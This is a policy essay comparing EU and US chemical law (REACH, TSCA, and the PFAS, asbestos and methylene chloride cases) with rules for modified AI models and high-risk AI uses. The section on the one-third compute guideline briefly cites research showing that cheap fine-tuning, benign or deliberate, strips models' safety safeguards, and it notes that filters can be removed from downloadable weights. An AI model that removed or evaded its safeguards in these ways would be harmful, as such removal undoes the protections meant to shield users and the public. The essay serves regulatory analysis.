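REACH and TSCA have opposite defaults. Under REACH, a user has to act if the supplier's scenario leaves out its use, even if no official has thought of that use. Under TSCA, a company may generally put an existing chemical to any use that EPA has not restricted, so EPA has to either foresee the new uses it wants to review or describe them very broadly. EPA took the broad approach in a 2020 rule on a group of PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), which break down very slowly in the environment and some of which may cause cancer. With few exceptions, the rule covered every use that was not already under way.

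### The Inhance case

Inhance Technologies, a Texas company, has fluorinated plastic containers since 1983 to create a barrier that stops pesticides, fuel and other contents from seeping through. It treats up to 200 million containers a year, according to *5th Circuit curbs EPA authority under chemical safety law* (Borst, 2024). EPA recommended fluorination in the 1990s as a way to meet its requirements, according to *What's New?*, a commentary by Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm that represented Inhance before the agency.

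EPA proposed the PFAS rule in January 2015 and invited companies to report existing uses so that it could exclude them. Its list of industries the rule might affect included carpet mills and oil refineries but not fluorination. Inhance reported nothing because neither it nor EPA knew that Inhance's process created PFAS. The rule became final in July 2020. Two months later, EPA learned of PFAS in a mosquito insecticide and then traced them to the container, according to its own account (EPA 2024).

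In March 2022 EPA accused Inhance of breaking the rule. The company continued fluorinating, but in December it submitted notices for nine PFAS under protest. A year later EPA ordered it to stop making them. EPA had found that three of the nine presented an unreasonable risk that only a ban on their manufacture could prevent, and that the other six might present an unreasonable risk. Inhance said the orders would bankrupt it.

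The court had to decide whether Inhance's process was a "new" use. EPA argued that a use was new if the agency had not known about it, while Inhance argued that its process could not be new after forty years. In March 2024 the court agreed with Inhance and cancelled the orders. It reasoned that section 5 requires notice before manufacture begins and that the factors EPA must consider concern the future. EPA can regulate existing uses under section 6, but it must then weigh costs when it chooses restrictions. The court thought that EPA's reading would let the agency avoid that step whenever it discovered an old process. It also found it unfair to penalise Inhance for failing to report a use that nobody had recognised.

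The court said that EPA could still regulate the containers under section 6, and it did not find that they were safe. In July 2024 EPA granted a petition from environmental groups and promised to start work promptly. It published a request for information that September (EPA 2024). The groups sued to force faster action. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Zeldin* (2026), the appeals court in Washington dismissed their case in May 2026 because they had not established standing. Beveridge & Diamond's June 2026 list of current and planned section 6 rules includes none on fluorination.

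Before the ruling, companies had to make sure EPA knew about their existing uses, or EPA could treat them as new. Beveridge & Diamond argues that the court has moved that burden in at least some cases. As a result, if nobody notices a hazard until a use is well established, EPA has to take the slower route, even though more people have been exposed by then.

A similar problem could easily arise with AI, because developers and their customers often discover what a model can do only after release. If a law required notice of "new" modifications, a company could argue that a model it had fine-tuned two years earlier was an existing product, even if a dangerous capability had only just been discovered. The American ruling has no force in Europe, but it suggests that legislators should base the duty to give notice on what the modified model can do, regardless of when it was modified.

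### When a customer becomes the provider of a system

Article 25 of the AI Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following.

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A staffing agency sells another firm's recruitment software under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer retrains recruitment software on its own hiring records in a way that the original provider had not planned for, and the change affects its accuracy |
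| Changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants |

The new provider must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and have the system assessed against the Act's requirements. The original provider no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that system, although it normally has to cooperate. If the system was rebranded, the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

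Under both Article 25 of the AI Act and Article 37 of REACH, a customer that goes beyond what the supplier assessed takes on new duties. But the chemical user has to assess only its own conditions of use, and the supplier remains responsible for the registration, whereas the AI customer takes over all the provider's duties. The AI customer also has no right to ask the original provider to cover the new purpose, and no exemption for small-scale use.

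On a plain reading, therefore, an employer with ten staff becomes a provider when it sets up a chatbot to rank applicants, probably without knowing it. Chemical users receive a data sheet that should describe the covered uses, yet only 120 companies notified ECHA in the first years of reporting. A chatbot comes with nothing so specific, so regulators should expect even fewer small businesses to recognise that they have a provider's duties. The original developer could help by warning customers when they set up the product for a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk.

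### The one-third guideline for models

The preamble to the AI Act says that companies can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it does not explain how large the change must be. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold in the rules, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for others.

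The modifier's documentation then has to cover only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledged that few modifiers would reach the threshold at first.

An example shows how far below the line a modification can fall. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, or weights, on 50 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that make up the training text. A common rule of thumb for estimating the compute is:

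training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A retailer then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of its own customer-service conversations. All the numbers are invented.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^25 |
| One-third line | – | 1 × 10^25 |
| Retailer's fine-tuning | 10 million | 6 × 10^18 |

The retailer would need about 1.7 million times as much compute to reach the threshold. Suppose also that the fine-tuned model now refuses fewer dangerous requests, which can happen without anyone intending it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened models' safeguards. This happened both in models with public weights and in models available only through the developer's servers. Other researchers removed safeguards deliberately,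 at fairly low cost, while largely preserving the models' abilities.

Under the guidelines, the retailer is not the provider of a new model. Article 25 does not apply to it either, because ordinary customer service is not a high-risk purpose. The retailer must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but neither the guidelines nor Article 25 requires it to check whether the safeguards still work.

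Inexpensive modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 study of techniques such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use other software. Most improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but a fivefold gain would bring it level, on the tested tasks, with a model trained with 2 × 10^25. The modifier might have used only 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make it a provider. The gains varied by task, so the modified model would not necessarily match the larger one in everything.

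The guideline does usefully spare many small companies. By early 2025 Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and few of the people who made them could have produced the documentation that large developers write. In this respect, the one-third line works like the one-tonne exemption in REACH. But a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't limit the harm a model can do in the way that a small quantity of a solvent usually limits how many people can be exposed to it.

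### Who should answer for a modified model

In a paper published a few months before the guidelines, Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider three approaches that governments could use separately or together: placing duties directly on modifiers, making the original developers guard against risky modifications, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing compensation law.

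Direct duties on modifiers could include registering, updating the model's documentation, testing it again, restoring lost safeguards and reporting incidents. A regulator could then act against the company that created the danger, and would learn more about who is modifying models and how. The main objection is the number of companies involved. One Microsoft service that permits modifications grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers are small, so costly duties could drive some out of the market and tempt others to ignore the law. They may also know too little about the original model to recognise what they have changed.

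The case for placing duties directly on the modifier is stronger if the weights are public. The modifier then has full access to the model and can test and repair it more thoroughly than a customer who works through the developer's servers. It may also be the only party that can still act, since the developer cannot recall the copy. But enforcement is harder, because while a regulator can find a company that sells a modified model, it may never identify an individual who posts one anonymously from another country.

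Placing the duties on developers would keep the number of regulated companies small. The law could require developers to monitor fine-tuning on their servers, check who their customers are, limit the amount of fine-tuning and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Many already do some of this. Williams and colleagues compare customer checks with the EU's rules on chemicals that can be made into explosives, under which suppliers must verify a buyer's purpose and report suspicious purchases. They also suggest that developers build a margin into their safety assessments, so that a model stays acceptably safe after the modifications customers are likely to make.

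But a developer cannot predict every modification, and some customers may disguise what they are doing. A developer that fears penalties might ban useful changes or keep extensive records of what its customers do. If the law bound only the developer, the developer could even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself. A regulator without powers over modifiers could not address these problems directly.

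Most upstream duties also become impractical once the weights are public, because they depend on the developer controlling its own servers. The developer can still put conditions in the licence, but these will not stop someone who intends to cause harm. Its remaining opportunity is before release, when it can fine-tune the model as an outsider might, measure what the modified model can do and decide whether to publish the weights.

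Voluntary guidance would be the easiest approach to introduce, and governments could use it to test requirements before making them law. Modifiers could use it to press developers for information about their models. Courts could also hold careless modifiers liable for harm, including kinds of harm that no regulator had foreseen. But people who remove safeguards on purpose will ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular modification caused their injury. Public weights make this harder, because a victim may be unable to find out who modified the model or which version somebody used.

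Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and, whenever governments regulate developers, requiring them to consider likely modifications. Governments should also watch for harm from modified models and be ready to impose direct duties on a small group of modifiers. In the paper's outline, these duties would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier has reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. That reason could be knowingly making a significant change to the model's safeguards, a warning from the developer, a marked gain in dangerous skills or a large amount of compute. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have taken effective measures to reduce it.

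This test would catch someone who deliberately removes safeguards with very little compute, which the one-third guideline does not. It might still miss the retailer, who does not know that anything has changed, much as Inhance did not know that it was making PFAS. A modest addition would require developers to supply a short standard test of the safeguards, and businesses to run it after fine-tuning a regulated model. The retailer would then either know that the safeguards had weakened or have evidence that they had held. For many businesses, this would cost far less than a full safety assessment. It would also follow the division of work in Article 37, where the supplier provides the hazard information and the user checks its own conditions.

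The case for going further depends partly on how much harm modified models cause. Williams and colleagues found few verified examples in early 2025, though they note that tracing an injury to a particular modification is difficult. News reports often describe misuse of an AI product without establishing whether anyone had altered the model inside it. If incident reports had to include the original model and any known modifications, regulators could begin to measure the problem.

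## Judging the whole product or each use separately

A regulator reviewing a solvent with dozens of uses can decide whether the solvent as a whole presents an unreasonable risk, or it can make a separate finding for each use, such as paint stripping or degreasing. EPA has done both under section 6 of TSCA. In September 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled EPA's methylene chloride rule, partly because the agency had judged the chemical as a whole. AI legislators have mostly regulated by use, which works only for the uses they think to list.

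### The asbestos ban

In 1989, after about ten years of work, EPA issued a three-stage ban on nearly all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that later decided the Inhance case, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

At the time, TSCA required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measures that would protect people adequately. According to the court, EPA therefore had to consider milder measures first, such as warning labels, and explain why each would fail before moving to a stricter one. But EPA had calculated the costs and benefits of only two options, a ban and no further regulation.

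The court also examined the ban product by product, using EPA's own estimates for the following thirteen years.

| Product | Cost of the ban ($ million) | Lives saved | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 128–227 | 3 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 23–34 | 0.32 | 72–106 |
| Roof coatings | 46–181 | 3.33 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 4–5 | 0.60 | 7–8 |

EPA expected the whole ban to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. For some products, the cost per life was more than ten times as high. The court said that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and coatings would save.

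Most of the ban's expected benefit came from brakes and similar products. The court found EPA's case strongest for these products but still rejected that part of the ban, because the agency had not properly examined whether cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often.

EPA did not ban another existing chemical under section 6 for more than 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome". EPA must now regulate to the extent necessary to end the unreasonable risk, and must compare the costs of its rule with those of one or more main alternatives instead of every milder option. Before it bans a use, it must also consider whether a feasible substitute will be available. Congress kept the requirement that "substantial evidence" support the rule, and courts can still overturn one that lacks it.

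### From priority list to final rule

A section 6 review now has a fixed order and a deadline for each step.

| Step | What EPA does | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | Decides whether the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, given a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure | 9 to 12 months |
| Scope | Lists the hazards, exposures, conditions of use and vulnerable groups it expects to consider | First 6 months of the evaluation |
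| Risk evaluation | Decides, without considering costs, whether the risk is unreasonable | 3 years, plus up to 6 months |
| Proposed rule | Proposes restrictions and invites comments | 1 year after the evaluation |
| Final rule | Issues the restrictions, considering costs and substitutes | 2 years after the evaluation, with extensions of up to 2 years |

A recent case is 1,2-dichloroethane, which companies use mainly to make vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC. EPA's final evaluation, announced on 5 May 2026, found an unreasonable risk to health under 15 conditions of use, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). The risks came from exposure at work, including among employees who do not handle the chemical. Without an extension, EPA has to propose a rule by about May 2027 and finish it a year later.

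EPA lists a chemical's uses at the scope stage, and the rest of the evaluation relies on that list. If EPA leaves a use out, it will not estimate the exposure from that use, and any estimate of total exposure to the chemical will be too low.

### Three versions of the rule on evaluations

Section 6 requires EPA to determine whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use". The first phrase can support a single finding on the substance as a whole, and the second can support a separate finding for each use. EPA has to choose between these readings in its procedural regulations, known as the framework rule, and each administration since 2017 has chosen differently.

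| Question | 2017 rule | 2024 rule | September 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does EPA judge? | Each condition of use | The whole chemical | Each condition of use |
| Which uses must it evaluate? | EPA claimed discretion to leave some out | All of them | EPA could leave some out |
| Can it assume that workers wear protective equipment? | The rule did not say; EPA often assumed it | No | EPA would consider evidence of what workers wear |

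Environmental groups challenged the 2017 rule, but in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, declined to decide the question of separate findings because EPA had not yet made any. By the time EPA issued the 2024 rule, it had revised its findings on several chemicals to cover the whole substance.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026), the latest proposal would let EPA exclude particular uses and also exposures that are unlikely to cause unreasonable risk. The agency planned to publish the final version in April 2026. The 2024 rule remains in effect until a final rule replaces it, although the Fifth Circuit has since rejected its central idea in the methylene chloride case.

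### Methylene chloride, 2020 to 2024

EPA published its evaluation of methylene chloride in June 2020 under the 2017 approach. The evaluation covered 53 conditions of use and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 but not in the other six, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026), a memorandum from a law firm that advises chemical companies. EPA found no unreasonable risk to the environment.

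After a change of administration, EPA announced in November 2022 that methylene chloride presented an unreasonable risk "as a whole chemical substance" (EPA 2022). It also stopped assuming that workers wear protective equipment. The single finding replaced 53 individual ones without changing the estimated exposure from any use. But dropping the equipment assumption did change the estimates, and EPA now counted 52 of the 53 uses as contributing to the risk. A respirator can bring a failing use below a ratio of 1, so assuming that workers wear one can change the finding.

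The final rule, issued in 2024, banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict conditions, according to the news article *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The banned uses made up three-quarters of the total, although an EPA official had told reporters that about half would end. For the uses that could continue, employers had to meet the eight-hour limit of 2 parts per million and keep the vapour below 16 parts per million over any 15 minutes. The 15-minute limit under the existing federal workplace rules was 125 parts per million.

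### What the Fifth Circuit decided in East Fork

Two companies, East Fork Enterprises and Epic Paint Company, challenged the rule as too strict, as did the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association for chemical makers. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged it as too weak. In May 2025, under the new administration, EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). At the June hearing, EPA defended most of the rest of the rule, and one judge called the rule a "very, very, very stringent regulation", according to Borst's *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule* (2025).

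On 15 September 2026 the court ruled for the companies, rejected the Sierra Club's challenge and cancelled both the rule and the risk finding behind it. The judges found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence.

In the court's view, EPA's main legal error was failing to judge each use separately. According to Jones, the court held that TSCA requires EPA to evaluate each condition of use and connect the evidence of unreasonable risk to the use it restricts. The court also emphasised that EPA may regulate only to the extent necessary to remove an unreasonable risk, and it thought the agency had come too close to imposing blanket bans and requiring near-zero risk. Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test that defeated the asbestos ban, but this reading restores some of the test's effect because EPA must again justify the restriction on each use.

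The faults in EPA's evidence would have mattered even if the court had accepted a single finding for the whole product. EPA had assumed that workers wore no protective equipment. The judges found that this assumption lacked substantial evidence and conflicted with EPA's past practice and with federal workplace standards. They also questioned whether EPA had shown why exposure limits had to be so far below the existing ones. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) describes the court as sharply critical of EPA's risk assessment methods, which the court found inconsistent with TSCA's requirement to use the best available science. EPA also may not dismiss information in its files without a robust justification.

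The legal error is probably the easier one for EPA to correct. In 2020 it found an unreasonable risk in 47 individual uses, so it could in principle return to separate findings and still restrict most of the same products. But the court's criticism of the science may also apply to some of the 2020 findings, and EPA would need better evidence on how often workers wear respirators and how well the respirators fit, which is hard to collect from people who strip bathtubs in private houses.

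Toxic-Free Future, a campaign group, complained that the decision undid 12 years of work on a chemical that can kill consumers and workers (Hitchcock 2026, in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*). The 2024 bans and exposure limits no longer apply. However, a 2019 EPA rule had already barred retailers from selling paint removers containing methylene chloride, as Judge Leval described in a 2021 decision on that rule. Cancelling a rule normally revives the rule it replaced, so the 2019 ban on consumer paint removers is probably still in force. It does not cover removers sold for commercial use, such as refinishing bathtubs.

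Fifth Circuit decisions bind only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but companies elsewhere can often find a local business to bring a challenge there. In June 2026, the court also had a pending case on EPA's 2024 ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the US. According to Latham & Watkins, that case also depends partly on how the court reads the statute.

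### Disposal routes left out of the decaBDE rule

On 13 May 2026, the Ninth Circuit faulted EPA for the opposite mistake in a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant used in plastics and textiles. DecaBDE persists in the environment and builds up in living things, and in 2016 Congress created a faster process for such chemicals. Under section 6(h), EPA can regulate them without a risk evaluation but must reduce exposure as far as practicable.

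EPA's rule restricted the manufacture and sale of decaBDE but largely left alone four routes of exposure: recycling plastic that contains it, disposing of waste, discharging wastewater from factories, and spreading contaminated sewage sludge on fields as fertiliser. Substantial evidence did not support leaving these routes out, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Ninth Circuit sent the rule back to EPA but left it in force meanwhile because the parties had asked it to, as Beveridge & Diamond explain in *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*.

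The ruling does not conflict with East Fork, because section 6(h) does not require a finding of unreasonable risk, whether for a use or for a chemical. In practice, though, the two cases mean that EPA needs evidence for each use it restricts and, under section 6(h), for each exposure route it decides to ignore. Disposal is easy to leave out of a list of uses because it begins after use ends, but a flame retardant that nobody buys any more can still reach people through old sofas and sludge.

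### One person and three uses

Judging each use separately can miss a risk that comes from several uses together. In a hypothetical case, a solvent is used in a factory adhesive and a household degreaser, and a nearby plant also releases it into the air. If EPA estimated a risk ratio of 0.4 for each of the three, each would pass on its own.

| Person | Adhesive at work | Degreaser at home | Air near the plant | Total |
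|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker who lives elsewhere | 0.4 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Neighbour of the plant who repairs bicycles | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Factory worker who repairs bicycles and lives near the plant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The last person is over the limit, but none of the three findings will reflect this. EPA could try to correct this by adding everyone's other exposures to each use before judging it. The adhesive, the degreaser and the plant would then each start from a background of 0.8 and fail at anything above 0.2. EPA would have grounds to restrict all three, although ending any one of them would bring the total down to 0.8. Cutting each use by slightly more than a sixth, from 0.4 to just under 0.33, would also bring the total under the limit. To choose between these remedies, EPA has to look at the three uses together and compare what each reduction would cost.

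A simpler method is to limit each source to a share of the safe dose. When EPA sets health-based targets for chemicals in drinking water, it often allows water to account for only 20% of the safe intake and leaves the rest for food, air and other sources. A similar limit on each use of a solvent would protect people exposed to several uses without anyone having to identify them, but it would be stricter than necessary for everyone else.

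Section 6 of TSCA gives EPA some room to consider combinations, because it refers to a risk from manufacture, processing, use or disposal, or from "any combination of such activities". But when EPA evaluates a chemical, the Act requires it only to say whether it considered combined exposures and why, not to add the exposures up.

EDF (2019) objected that EPA's draft evaluation of methylene chloride cited uncertainty as a reason for not accounting for combined exposures. EDF (2020) complained that the final version also ignored exposure of the general public. EPA had reasoned that it could leave out any release that another of its laws might cover, such as a release into the air. EDF campaigns for stricter rules, but EPA's own scientific advisers had also called this omission a serious deficiency.

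The 2022 revision did not close these gaps. According to its official notice, EPA changed the risk determination in the 2020 evaluation but not the underlying exposure analysis. For almost four years, methylene chloride therefore had a whole-chemical finding but no estimate of total exposure for people who encountered it in several places. A single finding makes it easier to act on combined exposure, but someone still has to calculate that exposure.

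### Arguments for each unit

Companies mainly object that a single finding casts suspicion on safe uses. Under the 2020 evaluation, six uses of methylene chloride had an official finding of no unreasonable risk, which a supplier could show to its customers. The 2022 revision withdrew those findings. EPA can still permit some uses after a single finding, as it did for 13 in the 2024 rule, but it can also restrict a use without first finding that the use is dangerous. The asbestos figures show how badly that can go, since the ban looked reasonable on average but its costs far outweighed its benefits for several uses.

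When unions and others challenged the 2024 framework rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that requiring EPA to consider every use would be impractical and would lengthen existing delays in evaluations. It also described TSCA as a gap-filling law, under which EPA should be able to leave a use to another statute that already covers it.

That argument is reasonable if the other statute does control the exposure. It is weaker when several laws each control only part of it. A clean-air rule can limit what leaves the plant and a workplace rule can limit the vapour in the factory, but neither covers the degreaser or considers the combined exposure from all three. TSCA is one of the few American laws under which a single agency could assess all three together, and its value in filling gaps left by other laws depends partly on the agency doing so.

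Some states also argued, in a brief in East Fork filed through the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2025), that the rule properly considered the risks of methylene chloride as a whole. Another group of states criticised EPA for judging each use of 1,4-dioxane separately (State Impact Center 2023). That solvent also forms as a by-product in some detergents, so factories and household drains can discharge it into the same river, and people downstream drink the combined amount.

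Judging each use separately can also stop states from restricting uses that look harmless on their own, even where the combined exposure is too high. This is because TSCA generally prevents states from introducing their own restrictions on a use once EPA finds that it presents no unreasonable risk.

Separate findings work best when each use exposes different people, as with a solvent confined to sealed equipment in two unrelated factories. When several uses are likely to expose the same people, as with chemicals in household products, air or drinking water, a finding limited to one use is more likely to be wrong. EPA could keep separate findings for most purposes and add one on the combined exposure of the most heavily exposed groups. The words "any combination of such activities" seem to allow this, but nobody can be sure until a court rules on such a finding.

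### High-risk uses in the AI Act and in Colorado

The EU's AI Act specifies in advance which uses are high-risk. The first group is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices and lifts. The second is about 25 uses in eight areas, listed in Annex III.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions |
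| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in electricity supply |
| Education | Deciding who is admitted to a university |
| Employment | Screening job applications |
| Essential services | Assessing whether someone can have a loan |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum applications |
| Justice and elections | Helping a judge interpret the law |

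A listed use is not always high-risk. A provider can avoid most of the duties if, for example, its system performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. This exception never applies to systems that profile individuals. The Commission can add uses to the list if they pose risks at least as great as those of the uses already listed, so the list can grow without a new act of parliament.

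The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, an employer that screens applicants with a chatbot does not have the high-risk duties described earlier, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in 2024. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The state delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version, which starts on 1 January 2027, drops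 the general duty of care and the impact assessments and focuses on transparency. Deployers must tell people when an automated system materially influences a consequential decision, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer a way to correct the data and obtain human review.

East Fork requires EPA to produce evidence for each use, but neither of these laws requires that of a regulator. The legislators made the findings themselves when they wrote the lists. This is much quicker than a section 6 review, which can take six years or more, and a company can read the list to see how the law treats its use. But the lists aren't based on a measured ratio, so the legislators could easily have included some fairly harmless uses and missed some harmful ones.

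Colorado's history also suggests that a use-based law can be hard to keep in place. Regulating each listed use affects an established industry, and banks, hospitals, insurers and employers all had reasons to ask for changes. EPA has had the same experience with solvents, where different companies are involved in each of the 53 uses and make their own arguments for an exemption.

### Combined effects of one model

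People can also meet the same AI model several times, but its effects do not combine in the way that doses of a solvent do. Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and someone applies to all three. If the errors are independent, the chance of three wrong rejections is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three products contain the same model and it makes the same mistakes in each, the chance could be as high as 10%, which would shut a hundred times as many qualified people out of every job. Reviewing each employer separately would not reveal the difference, because the error rate would be 10% in both cases. These numbers are invented, and real products will fall somewhere in between because integrators add their own instructions and data.

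The remedy also differs from the solvent case, where lower exposure helps. Here, employers could reduce the harm by using different models from one another, even if each model made just as many mistakes. No single employer can arrange that or see that it is needed, but a regulator could if providers of high-risk systems had to state which model they use. It could then test the popular models on the same set of applications and measure how often they reject the same people.

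### Models whose uses nobody can list

EPA could list 53 uses of methylene chloride because the solvent does only a few things, mainly dissolving and cleaning, and because companies generally buy it for a known purpose. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, since one person may use it in a single afternoon to draft a will, settle a family argument and write software for a pump.

One response is to list decisions instead of tasks. The AI Act and the Colorado law largely do this, so a new kind of software is covered as soon as someone uses it to decide who gets a loan. The method works where an institution makes a recognisable decision about a person. It does little for someone who asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine, because no institution has decided anything and the user may be the only person who knows the question was asked.

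Another option is to build the list from records of what people ask. Developers can sort the requests on their own servers into categories, and a regulator could review the most common ones first. But frequency is a poor guide to danger. If a service handled a billion requests a day and one in a million were for help with a serious cyberattack, that would still be 1,000 requests a day.

TSCA's definition of a chemical's conditions of use includes circumstances that are "reasonably foreseen", and EPA can require notice before a significant new use begins. Under the same approach, any unforeseen use of an AI model would go unreviewed until somebody noticed it. If the model had millions of users, unforeseen uses could be a large share of all its uses.

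Some review of the whole model therefore seems unavoidable. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess what the model can do before anyone knows all its uses. Such a review suits harms that follow from a capability wherever someone uses it, such as help with a cyberattack. It suits hiring much less well, because whether the software treats applicants fairly depends on the employer's data, instructions and checks. A legislator could sensibly require both a finding on the whole model for dangerous capabilities and separate findings on uses that involve decisions about people.

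East Fork suggests that such a law should state what the regulator has to judge. EPA lost years of work over a sentence that mentions both the substance and its conditions of use, and a law that required a regulator to decide whether "a model presents a risk in its uses" would invite the same lawsuit.

The law should also say what the regulator may assume about safeguards, AI's closest equivalent to a respirator. A model may refuse dangerous requests with its filters on and answer them with the filters off. A regulator that assumes working filters could approve a model that someone later releases for download without them, while a regulator that assumes no filters could reject a model that never leaves the developer's servers. Developers could test the model with and without filters and give evidence of how often each condition will occur. For a downloadable model, the result without filters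 should count most, because anyone who has the weights can remove the filters.

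## Bans and permits based on inherent hazard

A court found EPA's evidence on methylene chloride too weak, even though the agency had estimated exposures for dozens of uses. REACH has two tools that can rely more heavily on a substance's inherent hazard. Under authorisation, companies without a permit must stop using a substance by a set date. Restriction bans or limits a substance. An authority usually has to show a risk first, but for some consumer products the hazard class alone is enough. Neither the AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require a permit for a model because of what it can do, but several proposals would.

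### Authorisation

ECHA keeps a Candidate List of substances of very high concern and can add to it without an estimate of exposure. A substance qualifies if it can cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or if it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. ECHA can also add one that raises a comparable concern, as it did in February 2026 with the solvent n-hexane, according to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026).

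Listing a substance does not ban it, but companies that sell products containing more than 0.1% of it must tell their business customers and any consumer who asks. A separate EU law governs plastics that touch food. CHEM Trust's *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026), an article by a campaign group, reports that this law still lets manufacturers use 23 listed substances. The EU's food safety authority thought only the permission for melamine needed review.

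The Commission moves some of these substances to a shorter authorisation list and gives each a "sunset date". After that date, companies need an authorisation to use the substance or sell it for use. The application deadline is at least 18 months before the sunset date. A company that meets the deadline may keep using or selling the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides on its application.

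An applicant can succeed by showing adequate control, which roughly means a risk characterisation ratio below 1. REACH does not allow this for substances with no safe level or for those that persist and accumulate. For these substances, the applicant must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee (RAC) advises the Commission on the dangers, and its Socio-Economic Analysis Committee (SEAC) advises on costs, benefits and alternatives.

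### Restriction

For an ordinary restriction, a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a case that a substance poses an unacceptable risk across the EU. RAC and SEAC review the case, and the Commission adopts the restriction if enough member states agree. The restriction then binds every company, without anyone having to apply.

Article 68(2) of REACH lets the Commission restrict consumer use of substances that are known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. It can do so without demonstrating that the use poses a risk or obtaining the committees' opinions. In 2018 it used this power to limit 33 such substances in clothing, shoes and other textiles.

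| Tool | What triggers it | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Hazardous properties, then a place on the authorisation list | The company that wants to continue a use |
| Ordinary restriction | Evidence of unacceptable risk | A member state or ECHA |
| Consumer restriction under Article 68(2) | Hazard class and possible consumer use | Nobody has to demonstrate a risk |

Under the rule in the first row, the company carries the burden of proof, which EPA carries under TSCA section 6. If nobody knows enough about a use, the company loses its permit, at least in theory.

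### Applications, refusals and withdrawals

The Candidate List reached 253 entries on 4 February 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). The authorisation list is much shorter. In the presentation *Authorisation and Restrictions* (2025), ECHA official Doyle counted 59 substances on it and 585 uses that companies had applied to continue.

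No company had applied for permits to use 27 of the 59 listed substances. Some users had probably found substitutes, but others may have moved production abroad or never used much of the substance. The European Environment Agency's *Changes of market volumes of chemical subject to authorisation* found that EU action on the listed substances seemed to have considerably reduced their use in Sweden, but this does not show that the replacements were safer.

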